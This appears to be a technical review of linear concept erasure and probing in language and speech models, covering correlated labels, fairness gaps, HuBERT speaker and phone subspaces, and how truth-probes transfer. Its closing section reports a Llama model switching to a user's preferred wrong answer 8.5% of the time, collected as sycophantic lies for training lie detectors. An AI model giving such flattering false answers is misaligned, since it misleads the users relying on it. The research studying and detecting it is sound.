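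Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, shuffled the parent concepts as a control to distinguish between these explanations. In Gemma 2B, the cosine between p and c − p was close to zero for true parents but far from zero for shuffled ones. The test therefore distinguishes a concept's parent from an unrelated concept, but random word lists also pass it, so it can't distinguish a meaningful hierarchy from an invented one.

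Nava and Wyart also predicted that the directions along which word vectors vary most would first separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and then finer ones, such as birds from fish. Gemma's vectors fitted this prediction much better than the same vectors with shuffled word labels. The prediction came from a model that assumes only that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, and vectors built from that model also gave cosines near zero for true parents. Gemma's word vectors therefore reflect the hierarchy, but the near-zero cosines are not evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for representing it.

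## When two concepts are correlated in the data

When the labels for two concepts are correlated, their class-mean offsets can overlap even if a model keeps the concepts on separate axes. So although erasing profession from BERT's hidden states makes gender harder to predict, this doesn't by itself show that BERT mixes the two concepts.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, where 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men. The first coordinate of each hidden state is 1 for women and −1 for men. The second is 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Because most women are nurses and most men are surgeons, women average 0.6 on the profession coordinate and men average −0.6. The gender offset therefore lies along (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0). The profession offset lies along (0.6, 1), as in the earlier example with number and tense. The two offsets are 28° apart,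 whereas they would be at right angles if gender and profession were uncorrelated.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use a standard identity to separate the two sources of such an offset. If q is the share of nurses, then

Cov(h, gender) = average covariance within professions + q(1 − q) · (mean of nurses − mean of surgeons) · (share of women among nurses − share of women among surgeons).

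In the example, with gender coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, the first part is (0.32, 0), which lies along the gender axis. The second part is (0.18, 0.30), which lies along the profession offset and would be zero if both professions had the same share of women. The sum, (0.5, 0.3), points in the direction (1, 0.6).

An eraser that achieves linear guardedness for gender has to delete this tilted direction, and some profession information goes with it. To see how much, add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both coordinates. A probe that reads profession from the second coordinate is then right 97.7% of the time. Here is what a new profession probe can do after the erasure, for different degrees of correlation:

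| Labels agree for | Angle between offsets | Profession accuracy | Women nurses and male surgeons | Male nurses and women surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90° | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 70% | 46° | 90.6% | 86.7% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 28° | 80.2% | 75.4% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 13° | 66.0% | 62.3% | 99.8% |

Erasure damages the profession signal only for people who fit the correlation. At 80% agreement, it leaves only profession − 0.6 · gender (plus noise), which averages 0.4 for female nurses and 1.6 for male nurses. The table applies to LEACE, COV and SPLICE because they have the same kernel.

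Readout directions also tilt toward the correlated concept. In the noisy example, LDA's readout for gender puts about a sixth as much weight on the profession coordinate as on the gender coordinate, because profession helps predict gender when the gender coordinate is unclear.

### Probes that use other features without needing to

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a gender probe may also use profession, even when the two concepts occupy separate coordinates and the gender coordinates alone separate women from men without error.

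Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary on separable data if training continues indefinitely without a penalty. The probe will use profession if profession also separates women from men among the points nearest the boundary of a gender-only classifier, because adding a little weight on profession then moves all of those points further from the boundary.

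For example, suppose the biographies of male nurses and women surgeons state gender more plainly than the others, so that their gender coordinates are −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1. If a classifier uses only the gender coordinate, the nearest points are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The direction (1, 1), which gives gender and profession equal weight, increases this distance to 1.41. Max-margin training therefore chooses (1, 1), although both classifiers label every biography correctly.

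INLP, which removes one readout direction per round, then does the following:

| Person | Original (gender, profession) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Woman surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The first round of INLP makes female nurses indistinguishable from male surgeons. It also mixes the coordinates, so the one that held only profession now depends on gender. Some gender information survives, so INLP runs again and deletes the rest of the space. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the first round can corrupt the useful features in a way that later projections can't repair, and that enough further rounds can destroy the whole representation.

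Removing the class-mean offset avoids this outcome in the example. If 80% of people fit the correlation, the offset is (1.4, 0.6), and removing it leaves a value proportional to 1.4 · profession − 0.6 · gender. This value is 0.8 or 3.2 for nurses and −0.8 or −3.2 for surgeons, so a probe can still tell the professions apart perfectly.

Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help, and then froze the classifier. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's predictions. In one task, the classifier had to detect number words in synthetic sentences, and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, the level of random guessing, and did so faster when the number-word and length labels agreed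 more often.

Three tasks with real text gave similar results. In MultiNLI, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation. In two sets of tweets, where the concept was the author's gender or race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

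Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic sentences where the labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had become more sensitive to length by the time its accuracy began to drop. At that point, changing the length of a sentence changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These results are a problem for amnesic probing, in which researchers erase a concept from a model and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model used it. Here, performance dropped even though the classifiers did not use the concept. Some of the drop may come from freezing the classifiers, but amnesic probing normally freezes the model too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) propose replacing INLP with mean projection or LEACE in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*.

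Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any removal method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE don't use a trained classifier, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to them. They still remove a tilted direction when the labels are correlated.

Correlation also affects how leakage should be interpreted. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model adversarially to hide a concept in MultiNLI, the accuracy of a probe for the concept stopped falling at a level that depended on how often the concept label agreed with the main-task label. A probe could reach the same accuracy on hidden states that encoded only the main task. In the nurse and surgeon example, a probe given only someone's profession predicts gender with 80% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. Leakage of 80% could therefore mean either that the erasure removed gender and left profession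 intact, or that it failed.

### A fairer classifier, until someone refits it

People often erase gender to make a profession classifier fairer. Belrose and colleagues tested this in *LEACE* with a logistic regression classifier on BERT's hidden states for short biographies. For each profession, they computed the true-positive rate for women and for men, which is the share of each group in that profession that the classifier identifies correctly. They then took the root mean square of the differences between the two rates across professions.

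| Classifier | Accuracy | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Same classifier after LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Refitted after LEACE | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered accuracy by two points and more than halved the gap in true-positive rates between women and men. The correlation between women's advantage in true-positive rate and their share of the profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier to the erased hidden states raised accuracy by 0.8 points but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

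The refitted classifier can do this because LEACE equalizes the average hidden states of all women and all men, while the true-positive gap compares women and men within the same profession. When the labels are correlated, these goals can conflict. In the noisy nurse and surgeon example, the original classifier has no gap, identifying 97.7% of nurses of either gender, but a classifier retrained after gender is erased identifies 99.7% of male nurses and only 75.4% of female nurses.

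BERT's original classifier had a gap in the opposite direction, favouring the more common gender in each profession. Part of LEACE's benefit may therefore come from shifting the scores against that gender rather than from preventing the classifier from using gender. Low leakage doesn't guarantee a small gap, so someone who wants a fairer classifier should measure the gap after all retraining is complete.

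### Erased overall but readable within each class

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the concept are correlated two-class labels. Suppose an eraser gives women and men the same mean hidden state overall, but the means for nurses and surgeons still differ. Then women and men must have different means within at least one profession.

The reason is easiest to see for a score that separates the professions by the same distance d for both genders. Women are more often nurses, which by itself would give them a higher average score than men. If β is the share of women who are nurses minus the share of men who are, this difference is β · d. The overall averages can only be equal if women score lower than men within each profession by the same amount:

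women's mean − men's mean, within a profession = −β · d.

In the example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and d is 2, so the difference is −1.2. This equals the average for female nurses, 0.4, minus the average for male nurses, 1.6.

He and colleagues use the term "conditional leakage" for the information that remains within a task class. They measured it in image models, using chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the concept to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed pneumothorax, so the two labels were strongly correlated (β ≈ 0.77).

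They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the scores for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
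| Tube within diagnosis classes, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within diagnosis classes, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the hidden states still contained information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, since the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.771 within the diagnosis classes. A standard check would miss this because it compares the AUROC of a probe using only the hidden states, 0.804, with the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

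The theorem concerns linear information, so it explains only part of that 0.771. The linear probe's 0.606 is closer to the relevant figure, but it also includes error from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and testing the probe on another. When He and colleagues removed that error by fitting LEACE on the same hidden states used for the probe, the linear probe still reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis classes. The conflict therefore does cause some leakage, but only a small part of the total, most of which is non-linear.

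Their experiments on photographs of faces support the same conclusion. Across 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, probes within the task classes averaged between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, depending on the image model. But a neural network without the task label did about as well, at 0.863 to 0.903. For the model CLIP, a linear probe given the task label reached only 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the third of pairs with the strongest correlation.

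He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) as an alternative. It removes the covariance with the concept inside each task class and leaves the part that comes from the correlation between the labels. In the nurse and surgeon example, it would delete the gender axis (1, 0) instead of the tilted direction (1, 0.6). Profession would stay fully readable, and a probe could guess gender from profession alone with 80% accuracy. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, without increasing what the best probe could detect within classes. The advantage was much smaller for the faces, where most pairs were only weakly correlated, and it was not significant after correction.

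A concept can therefore have two different smallest subspaces to remove, both determined by the data. Removing one makes the concept linearly unreadable across the whole dataset. Removing the other makes it linearly unreadable within every class of a particular task, so that subspace also depends on which task the researcher chooses.

### Keeping facts while erasing stereotypes

SPLICE removes one concept while preserving the hidden states' covariance with another. It can't resolve the conflict, because it also makes the overall means equal and preserves the linear signal for the task, which are the two conditions of the theorem. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLICE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear probes. Any benefit of SPLICE is more likely to appear in a model whose later weights stay frozen.

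Holstege and colleagues tested such a case with three Llama language models. Gender can be part of a word's meaning, as with "grandmother", or only a stereotype, as with "nurse". They scored stereotyped and factual gender separately, then used SPLICE's projection to erase the stereotyped score while preserving covariance with the factual one. They then estimated how strongly the model's predictions depended on each score, using a test set in which the two were uncorrelated.

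| Llama 2 7B | Coefficient for factual gender |
|---|---|
| Original model | 15.71 |
| After LEACE | 12.14 |
| After SPLICE | 24.27 |

LEACE weakened the model's use of factual gender, while SPLICE strengthened it well beyond its original level. When Holstege and colleagues applied the projection to more layers, the coefficient rose to 37.94 and then 78.17.

Such an increase is hard to call preservation. SPLICE preserves a covariance in the data used to fit it, but when the labels are correlated in that data, it does not preserve the model's behaviour. In the earlier example of a verb's number s and tense t, SPLICE scales up what is left after erasing number, so the second coordinate changes from t to 1.56t − 0.94s. A frozen layer that reads this coordinate now responds 56% more strongly to t and also responds negatively to s. The dependence on s would become visible on a test set where s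 and t are uncorrelated.

The Llama coefficients come from a much more complicated model, but the same kind of amplification could plausibly explain them. Whether this amplification is desirable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the model to favour facts over stereotypes may prefer SPLICE. An experimenter trying to remove one concept and keep everything else unchanged would want a coefficient of 15.71, and LEACE comes closer to that.

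Holstege and colleagues also found that LEACE kept only 7% of the hidden states' covariance with the task when the association between the concept and the task reached 0.9. This is a strong reason to look for alternatives. But on the full set of biographies, SPLICE preserved the profession signal while reducing the true-positive gap between women and men less than LEACE did.

### Separate measurements and separate control

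Labels in natural text are correlated to an unknown degree, so it helps to know how much correlation the methods can tolerate. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Their grammar let them set the correlation between these concepts, for instance by making positive sentences more likely to be about science.

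They used these sentences to train featurizers, which convert a hidden state into a list of features that ideally correspond to one concept each. Most were sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to reconstruct hidden states from a few active features at a time. They also trained supervised probes for comparison. The hidden states came from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Supervised probes identified the concepts best. Their scores, like those of most other methods, stayed fairly stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. One type of autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of examples, continued to score well until the concepts were perfectly correlated. In theory, two examples in which the concepts don't vary together are enough to distinguish the concepts, so the decline comes from the limits of the training methods, not from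 a lack of information in the data.

By the usual measures, the autoencoders separated the concepts well. Most features responded to a single concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the features could also be used to change one concept without changing the others. They set one feature to five times its maximum value, ran the rest of the model, and used probes on the final layer to see which concepts had changed.

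The target concept changed as intended, but many other concepts changed too. Mueller and colleagues define selectivity as the size of the change in the target divided by the total change in all the other concepts. In Pythia-70M, the standard autoencoder averaged 0.30, so the unintended changes together were more than three times as large as the intended one. The average was the same whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects.

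Being able to measure concepts separately thus did not guarantee being able to control them separately. However, Mueller and colleagues chose which features to change by their estimated effect on the final layer, not by how well they tracked a concept in the input. The feature they changed may therefore not have been the one that best measured the concept.

They also changed two features at once and found that the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects. They interpret this as a sign that the features act on separate subspaces. However, if the rest of the model responds roughly linearly, the effects would add up even if both features pointed in the same direction. The result shows that the effect of a combined change can be predicted from the separate effects, but it is weak evidence that the subspaces are separate.

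## Phones and speakers in HuBERT

In the BERT experiments, every part of the biography data has the same two genders and 28 professions. With HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues could also study a concept whose classes change from one dataset to the next. They labelled each frame of audio with its speaker and with one of 39 English phones, which are speech sounds such as the "s" in "see". All English recordings use the same phones, but new ones usually come from new speakers.

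HuBERT learns from audio without transcripts, phone labels or speaker labels. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sort short stretches of audio into clusters, hide parts of each recording and train the model to predict which clusters the hidden parts belong to. Meta AI, which released the model, describes alternating between clustering and prediction, so the clusters improve along with the model.

### Earlier evidence of orthogonal subspaces

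Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) had already found evidence that speech models represent phones and speakers separately. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, they studied models that learn by predicting upcoming audio. In the largest, CPC-big, they computed the mean hidden state for each of 40 speakers and 39 phones, then found the directions along which each set of means varies most. For the 20 speaker directions with the most variance, the cosine with the closest phone direction averaged 0.13, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

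This figure is unremarkable by itself, because CPC-big's hidden states have 512 dimensions, where even a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the closest of a few dozen phone directions. But *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the two strongest speaker directions and the two strongest phone directions are closely aligned in an untrained copy of CPC-big. Training must therefore have reduced the alignment, though some overlap remains. When Liu and colleagues analysed the means for every combination of speaker and phone, two of the 13 strongest directions carried both kinds of information, and both separated male from female voices.

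Cosines don't reflect how much variance each direction accounts for, so Mohamed and colleagues proposed cumulative residual variance. They remove the speaker directions one at a time, starting with the one that accounts for the most speaker variance, and record how much of the variance between phone means is left. They then average these amounts, weighting each step by its direction's share of the speaker variance.

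For example, suppose the strongest speaker direction accounts for 80% of the variance between speakers and a second direction for the other 20%. If removing the first deletes 10% of the original phone variance and removing the second deletes another 50%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If the first deleted 50% and the second another 10%, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. Overlap with a strong speaker direction lowers the score more than the same overlap with a weak one. The measure is also asymmetric, so the score can differ if phone directions are removed from the speaker means instead.

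All six trained models in the study, including HuBERT, kept most of the phone variance. Within each model, layers with higher scores tended to have more accurate phone probes. The rank correlations were between 0.54 and 0.78 for HuBERT and the four other models of the same general design. How evenly the phone means spread over different directions predicted phone accuracy better than the scores did.

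But these measures can't replace probes, because a probe can read a concept from a direction with very little variance. Naowarat and colleagues point out that the earlier studies did not test what a probe could read inside each subspace, and tested interference only by removing speakers. Liu and colleagues did measure a form of speaker leakage, however. Removing a subspace estimated from the same 40 speakers lowered a speaker probe's accuracy from 99.6% to 17.7%, while removing one estimated from 251 other speakers lowered it only to 34.5%, so a speaker subspace partly carried over to new people.

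### Scores for phones and speakers

Naowarat and colleagues took hidden states from HuBERT's eleventh layer, the best layer for phone tasks. They estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks. They then trained and tested the probes on 40 other speakers, using 70% of each person's speech for training and the rest for testing. The speaker probe therefore had to learn to recognize people whose speech had not been used to estimate the subspace.

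Here are the scores, in percent:

| Concept | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| | LDA | 82.5 | 86.0 | 94.6 | 22.0 |
| | CPCA | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.6 | 21.1 |
| | COV | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| | Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| | *Best case* | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
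| Speakers | Logistic regression | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
| | LDA | 48.8 | 63.6 | 88.3 | 12.4 |
| | CPCA | 18.1 | 54.3 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| | COV | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| | Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| | *Best case* | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

Naowarat and colleagues conclude that phone information is well contained. This fits LEACE's retention, but its leakage of 29.6% is well above the baseline of 7.8%, so about a quarter of the accuracy above the baseline remains after erasure. Phone information is also redundant, as gender information is in BERT. A probe predicts phones with 87.0% accuracy inside the logistic regression subspace and 85.6% outside it.

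These scores concern only the phone being spoken in a given frame. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) argues that a frame also carries information about the previous and next phones, and that each position has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. If so, HuBERT's "phone subspace" is only the subspace for the current phone, and there are others for the neighboring phones.

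Speaker information is much harder to contain in a subspace than phone information. A probe recognizes speakers with 48.9% accuracy inside LEACE's subspace and 54.4% after the subspace is removed. In the random subspaces, accuracy is 57.9% for phones but only 7.5% for speakers, although the numbers of classes are almost the same. Phones evidently affect HuBERT's hidden states in many more directions, or more strongly, than speakers do.

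LEACE again matches LDA on retention and purity, and it matches COV on leakage and interference, this time to within 0.3 points in all eight comparisons. This helps explain the purity scores for speakers, which vary more than any other disentanglement score in the table.

A probe predicts phones with 61.3% accuracy from the CPCA speaker subspace. Liu and colleagues found that speaker subspaces of this kind are nearly perpendicular to the phone directions in other models. A subspace for one concept can still contain information about a nearly perpendicular one if the second concept moves the hidden states much more than the first. Suppose a change of phone moves a hidden state by 10 units along a line whose cosine with a speaker direction is 0.13. The position along the speaker direction then changes by 1.3 units. If two speakers differ by only 1 unit along that direction, the phone affects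 the position more than the speaker does.

A probe on LEACE's speaker subspace predicts phones with only 11.7% accuracy, close to the 7.8% baseline. The phone changes constantly while one person is talking, so it is noise for a speaker classifier. The readout that LEACE shares with LDA cancels this noise, while CPCA and COV do not.

The other disentanglement scores are less informative because, as in BERT, random subspaces do nearly as well. A random subspace has a purity of 92.5% for phones, and removing random directions raises the phone error by 0.2 points. The evidence from removing phones is slightly better. Speakers remain 78.8% predictable after removing LEACE's phone subspace and 77.5% after removing a random one, so the phone subspace seems to avoid speaker information.

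### Estimating a subspace from other speakers

A linear probe for 40 speakers uses at most 39 independent directions, so some 39-dimensional subspace must have the full retention of 79.9%. Retention for speakers is low because the 40 speakers in the estimation data don't determine which subspace that is, not because there are too few dimensions.

To test whether the change of speakers was responsible, Naowarat and colleagues estimated LEACE's subspace from the same recordings they used to train the probes. Leakage fell to the 2.7% baseline, and the other scores came close to their best cases. The researchers take these results as support for their earlier suspicion that the original subspace was overfitted to its 40 speakers.

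The fall in leakage is weak evidence by itself, because LEACE always reduces leakage on the examples used to fit it. Other recordings of the probed speakers would have made a cleaner test. Still, new speakers are the more likely cause of the leakage, because each speaker in the original estimation data contributed about 7.5 minutes of speech, or more than 20,000 frames, so the class means should be fairly accurate for those speakers.

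When the subspace was estimated from 1,172 speakers and kept at 40 dimensions, retention rose from 48.9% to 60.9% and leakage fell from 54.4% to 39.7%. The larger dataset also has about three times as much speech per speaker, so the number of speakers may not account for all of the improvement. Even with more speakers and more speech from each, the subspace misses a lot of what distinguishes new speakers.

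One reason is that 40 dimensions may be too few. The class-mean offsets of 1,172 speakers can span all 768 dimensions of the full space. If they do, linear guardedness for all those speakers requires deleting the entire hidden state. Any useful eraser has to stop earlier and accept some leakage, so Naowarat and colleagues varied the number of dimensions:

| Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
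|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Best case* | 80.0 | 2.7 | 92.1 | 12.2 |
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 768 (full space) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

As the number of dimensions increases, containment improves and disentanglement gets worse. This is unavoidable if each larger subspace contains the smaller ones, so the table mainly shows how quickly each score changes.

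Removing more dimensions to erase speakers at first does little harm to phone information. Going from 40 to 200 dimensions lowers leakage by 24.3 points and raises the phone error outside the subspace by only 0.8. The next 300 dimensions lower leakage by another 8.5 points and raise that error by 3.9. Beyond 500 dimensions the phone error rises steeply, reaching 36.6% when 700 are removed, while speakers remain 3.7% predictable, still above the baseline.

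Purity falls much sooner. At 500 dimensions, a probe predicts phones with 69.8% accuracy inside the speaker subspace and 82.9% outside it, so both parts contain a lot of phone information. The purity scores depend on more than size, though. LEACE's 400-dimensional speaker subspace has a purity of 44.9%, slightly better than the 42.3% of a random 40-dimensional subspace. LEACE seems to add the directions that carry the least phone information first.

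The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to recognize voices regardless of what they are saying needs high retention and purity, and might stop at 100. For hiding the speaker while keeping the words intelligible, leakage and interference matter more, and one might remove 300 or more. Even that may not protect the speaker's identity, because the probes classify one 20-millisecond frame at a time, and an attacker with a whole recording could combine evidence from many frames.

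### Other layers of HuBERT

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the LEACE measurements in every layer, again estimating from 40 speakers. Phone retention is near its best case throughout, and phone leakage changes little. Speaker retention and leakage are both much higher in the early layers, and leakage is lowest in the middle layers.

Retention and leakage for speakers rise and fall together across layers. If some layers only made the speaker subspace easier to find, retention would be higher and leakage lower in those layers. The pattern therefore suggests that the layers differ mainly in how much speaker information they hold, and that 40 speakers are too few to locate it in any of them. Removing either concept leaves the other intact in all layers. Purity is also close to its best case, apart from a slight drop for phones in the early layers.

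### Concepts with open-ended classes

A subspace estimated from one group of speakers partly works for another, which suggests that voices differ along shared dimensions. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) looked for such dimensions in WavLM, a model related to HuBERT, by averaging its hidden states over each recording and running principal component analysis on the averages. The direction of greatest variance follows pitch and separates male from female voices almost perfectly. The second correlates with loudness and speaking rate, and several others correlate with a single trait, such as one of the resonances that shape vowels.

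They also moved the hidden states of a recording along the first direction and converted them back to audio. This changed the pitch of the voice but left its loudness fairly stable. If HuBERT has similar directions, 40 people would be enough to find the strongest traits, and subtler ones would require more people and more dimensions. This would fit the diminishing returns in the table, though nobody has matched HuBERT's speaker subspace to such traits. Some of WavLM's directions also correlate with noise levels, so a probe trained to identify speakers may partly learn recording conditions.

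Naowarat and colleagues expect the same difficulty with faces and with the world's languages, where researchers also have to estimate a subspace from a sample of the classes. The smallest subspace to remove is unique only for a fixed list of classes, and nobody can list every possible speaker. For concepts like these, the estimated subspace is at best an approximation, and researchers have to choose its size.

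Another option is to change the model so that a compact speaker subspace exists. *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (2026) reports doing this with only 32 speakers. The method further trains an existing speech model with a loss designed to produce separate subspaces for speakers and content. On data unlike its training data, the model became better at verifying whether recordings come from the same person and outperformed human listeners. Learning the two subspaces together was no better than learning them separately. The paper leaves a direct penalty on leakage to future work, so good verification within the speaker subspace is not yet evidence that the rest of the hidden state is free of speaker information.

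## How far a subspace carries over to new samples and datasets

An estimated subspace usually fits the examples used to find it better than it fits new ones. *LEACE* proves that its eraser removes everything a linear predictor could use to recover the concept, but only for the distribution whose means go into the formula. In practice those means come from a sample, and new examples from the same source have slightly different means. The means of another dataset can differ much more, because its topics, wording and labelling may all be different.

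### Sampling error in erasure

We can calculate the leakage caused by sampling error in an idealized case. Suppose a concept has two equally common classes, and the hidden states in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. Let δ be the true difference between the class means and d the difference in the sample used to fit the eraser. The sampling error is e = d − δ.

The eraser P sends d to zero. After erasure, the class means of new examples therefore differ by

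Pδ = P(d − e) = −Pe.

All that remains is sampling error, minus the part of it that lies along d.

To see how well a probe can read this remainder, we can measure each direction in units of the within-class standard deviation, as whitening does. If the fitting sample has n₁ examples of one class and n₂ of the other, the error in each whitened coordinate has variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so the squared length of the error over D coordinates is about D(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). When D is large, removing one direction hardly changes this squared length.

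If two normal classes have means r standard deviations apart, the best boundary lies halfway between them and classifies a share Φ(r/2) of the points correctly. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The best accuracy a new probe can reach after erasure is therefore about

Φ(½ √(D(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))).

For hidden states with 768 dimensions, as in BERT, this gives:

| Examples per class used to fit the eraser | Predicted leakage |
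|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.2% |
| 10,000 | 57.8% |
| 100,000 | 52.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.8% |

With 1,000 examples per class, an eraser that is perfect on the sample it was fitted to still lets a new probe reach 73% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The leakage depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples, so a model with 8,192 dimensions needs almost 11 times as many examples to reach the same level. The size of the rarer class matters most, and with 1,000 examples of one class and 100,000 of the other, the predicted accuracy is still 67.0%.

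These figures apply to LEACE, COV and mean projection, because all three delete the estimated offset. They are upper estimates, partly because the formula assumes that the probe has unlimited training data. A probe that also had to find its direction from 1,000 examples per class would reach about 67% instead of 73%, even if it knew the covariance. The formula also assumes that the classes were originally much further apart than the sampling error. If they weren't, the figures can be too high, because erasure can't leave more of a concept than was there before.

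Sampling error alone could explain why a probe still predicts gender with 58.6% accuracy after LEACE in BERT, but only if the eraser was fitted on a fairly small training split. Naowarat and colleagues do not state the size of their split. With the actual shares of the two genders, the calculation gives 58.6% when the eraser is fitted on about 18,000 biographies. With 250,000 biographies it gives 53.8%, barely above the majority baseline of 53.5%.

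Gender leakage was 68.5% in the fine-tuned BERT, which suggests that something else also contributes. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of dimensions, so if the number of biographies was also the same, the formula predicts no increase. One possible cause is that the model was fine-tuned on the same biographies used to fit the eraser, which could make their hidden states systematically different from those of new biographies.

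### Truth and deception in new datasets

The subspace was harder to estimate for unseen speakers because the classes were new. A new dataset can instead keep the same two classes, such as true and false, and change everything else. Researchers have studied this kind of transfer most closely for truthfulness and deception, because a lie detector is of little use if it only works on the kind of lie it was trained on.

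Most of these studies report AUROC, which for a truth probe is the chance that a true statement scores higher than a false one. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank them in the wrong order, and a value of 0 means it always does. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold between "true" and "false", so a probe with a high AUROC on a new dataset may still need a new threshold to classify statements accurately.

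Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with 8,192-dimensional hidden states. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two conditionals
- fictional, such as who carried the One Ring
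- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

There were about 4,000 ethical examples and 1,200 of each other type.

Two further datasets concerned lying. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again as a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, which it did 8.5% of the time. For the other dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies because they violated the user's expectation.

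Logistic regression probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies scored only 0.60 on definitional statements, and a probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

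The inverted probe's score of 0.28 is further from 0.5 than the sycophancy probe's 0.60, so the inverted probe carries more information about ordinary truth, although it ranks the statements in the wrong order. This makes sense if the probe partly tracks literal truth, because the labels in its training data were reversed.

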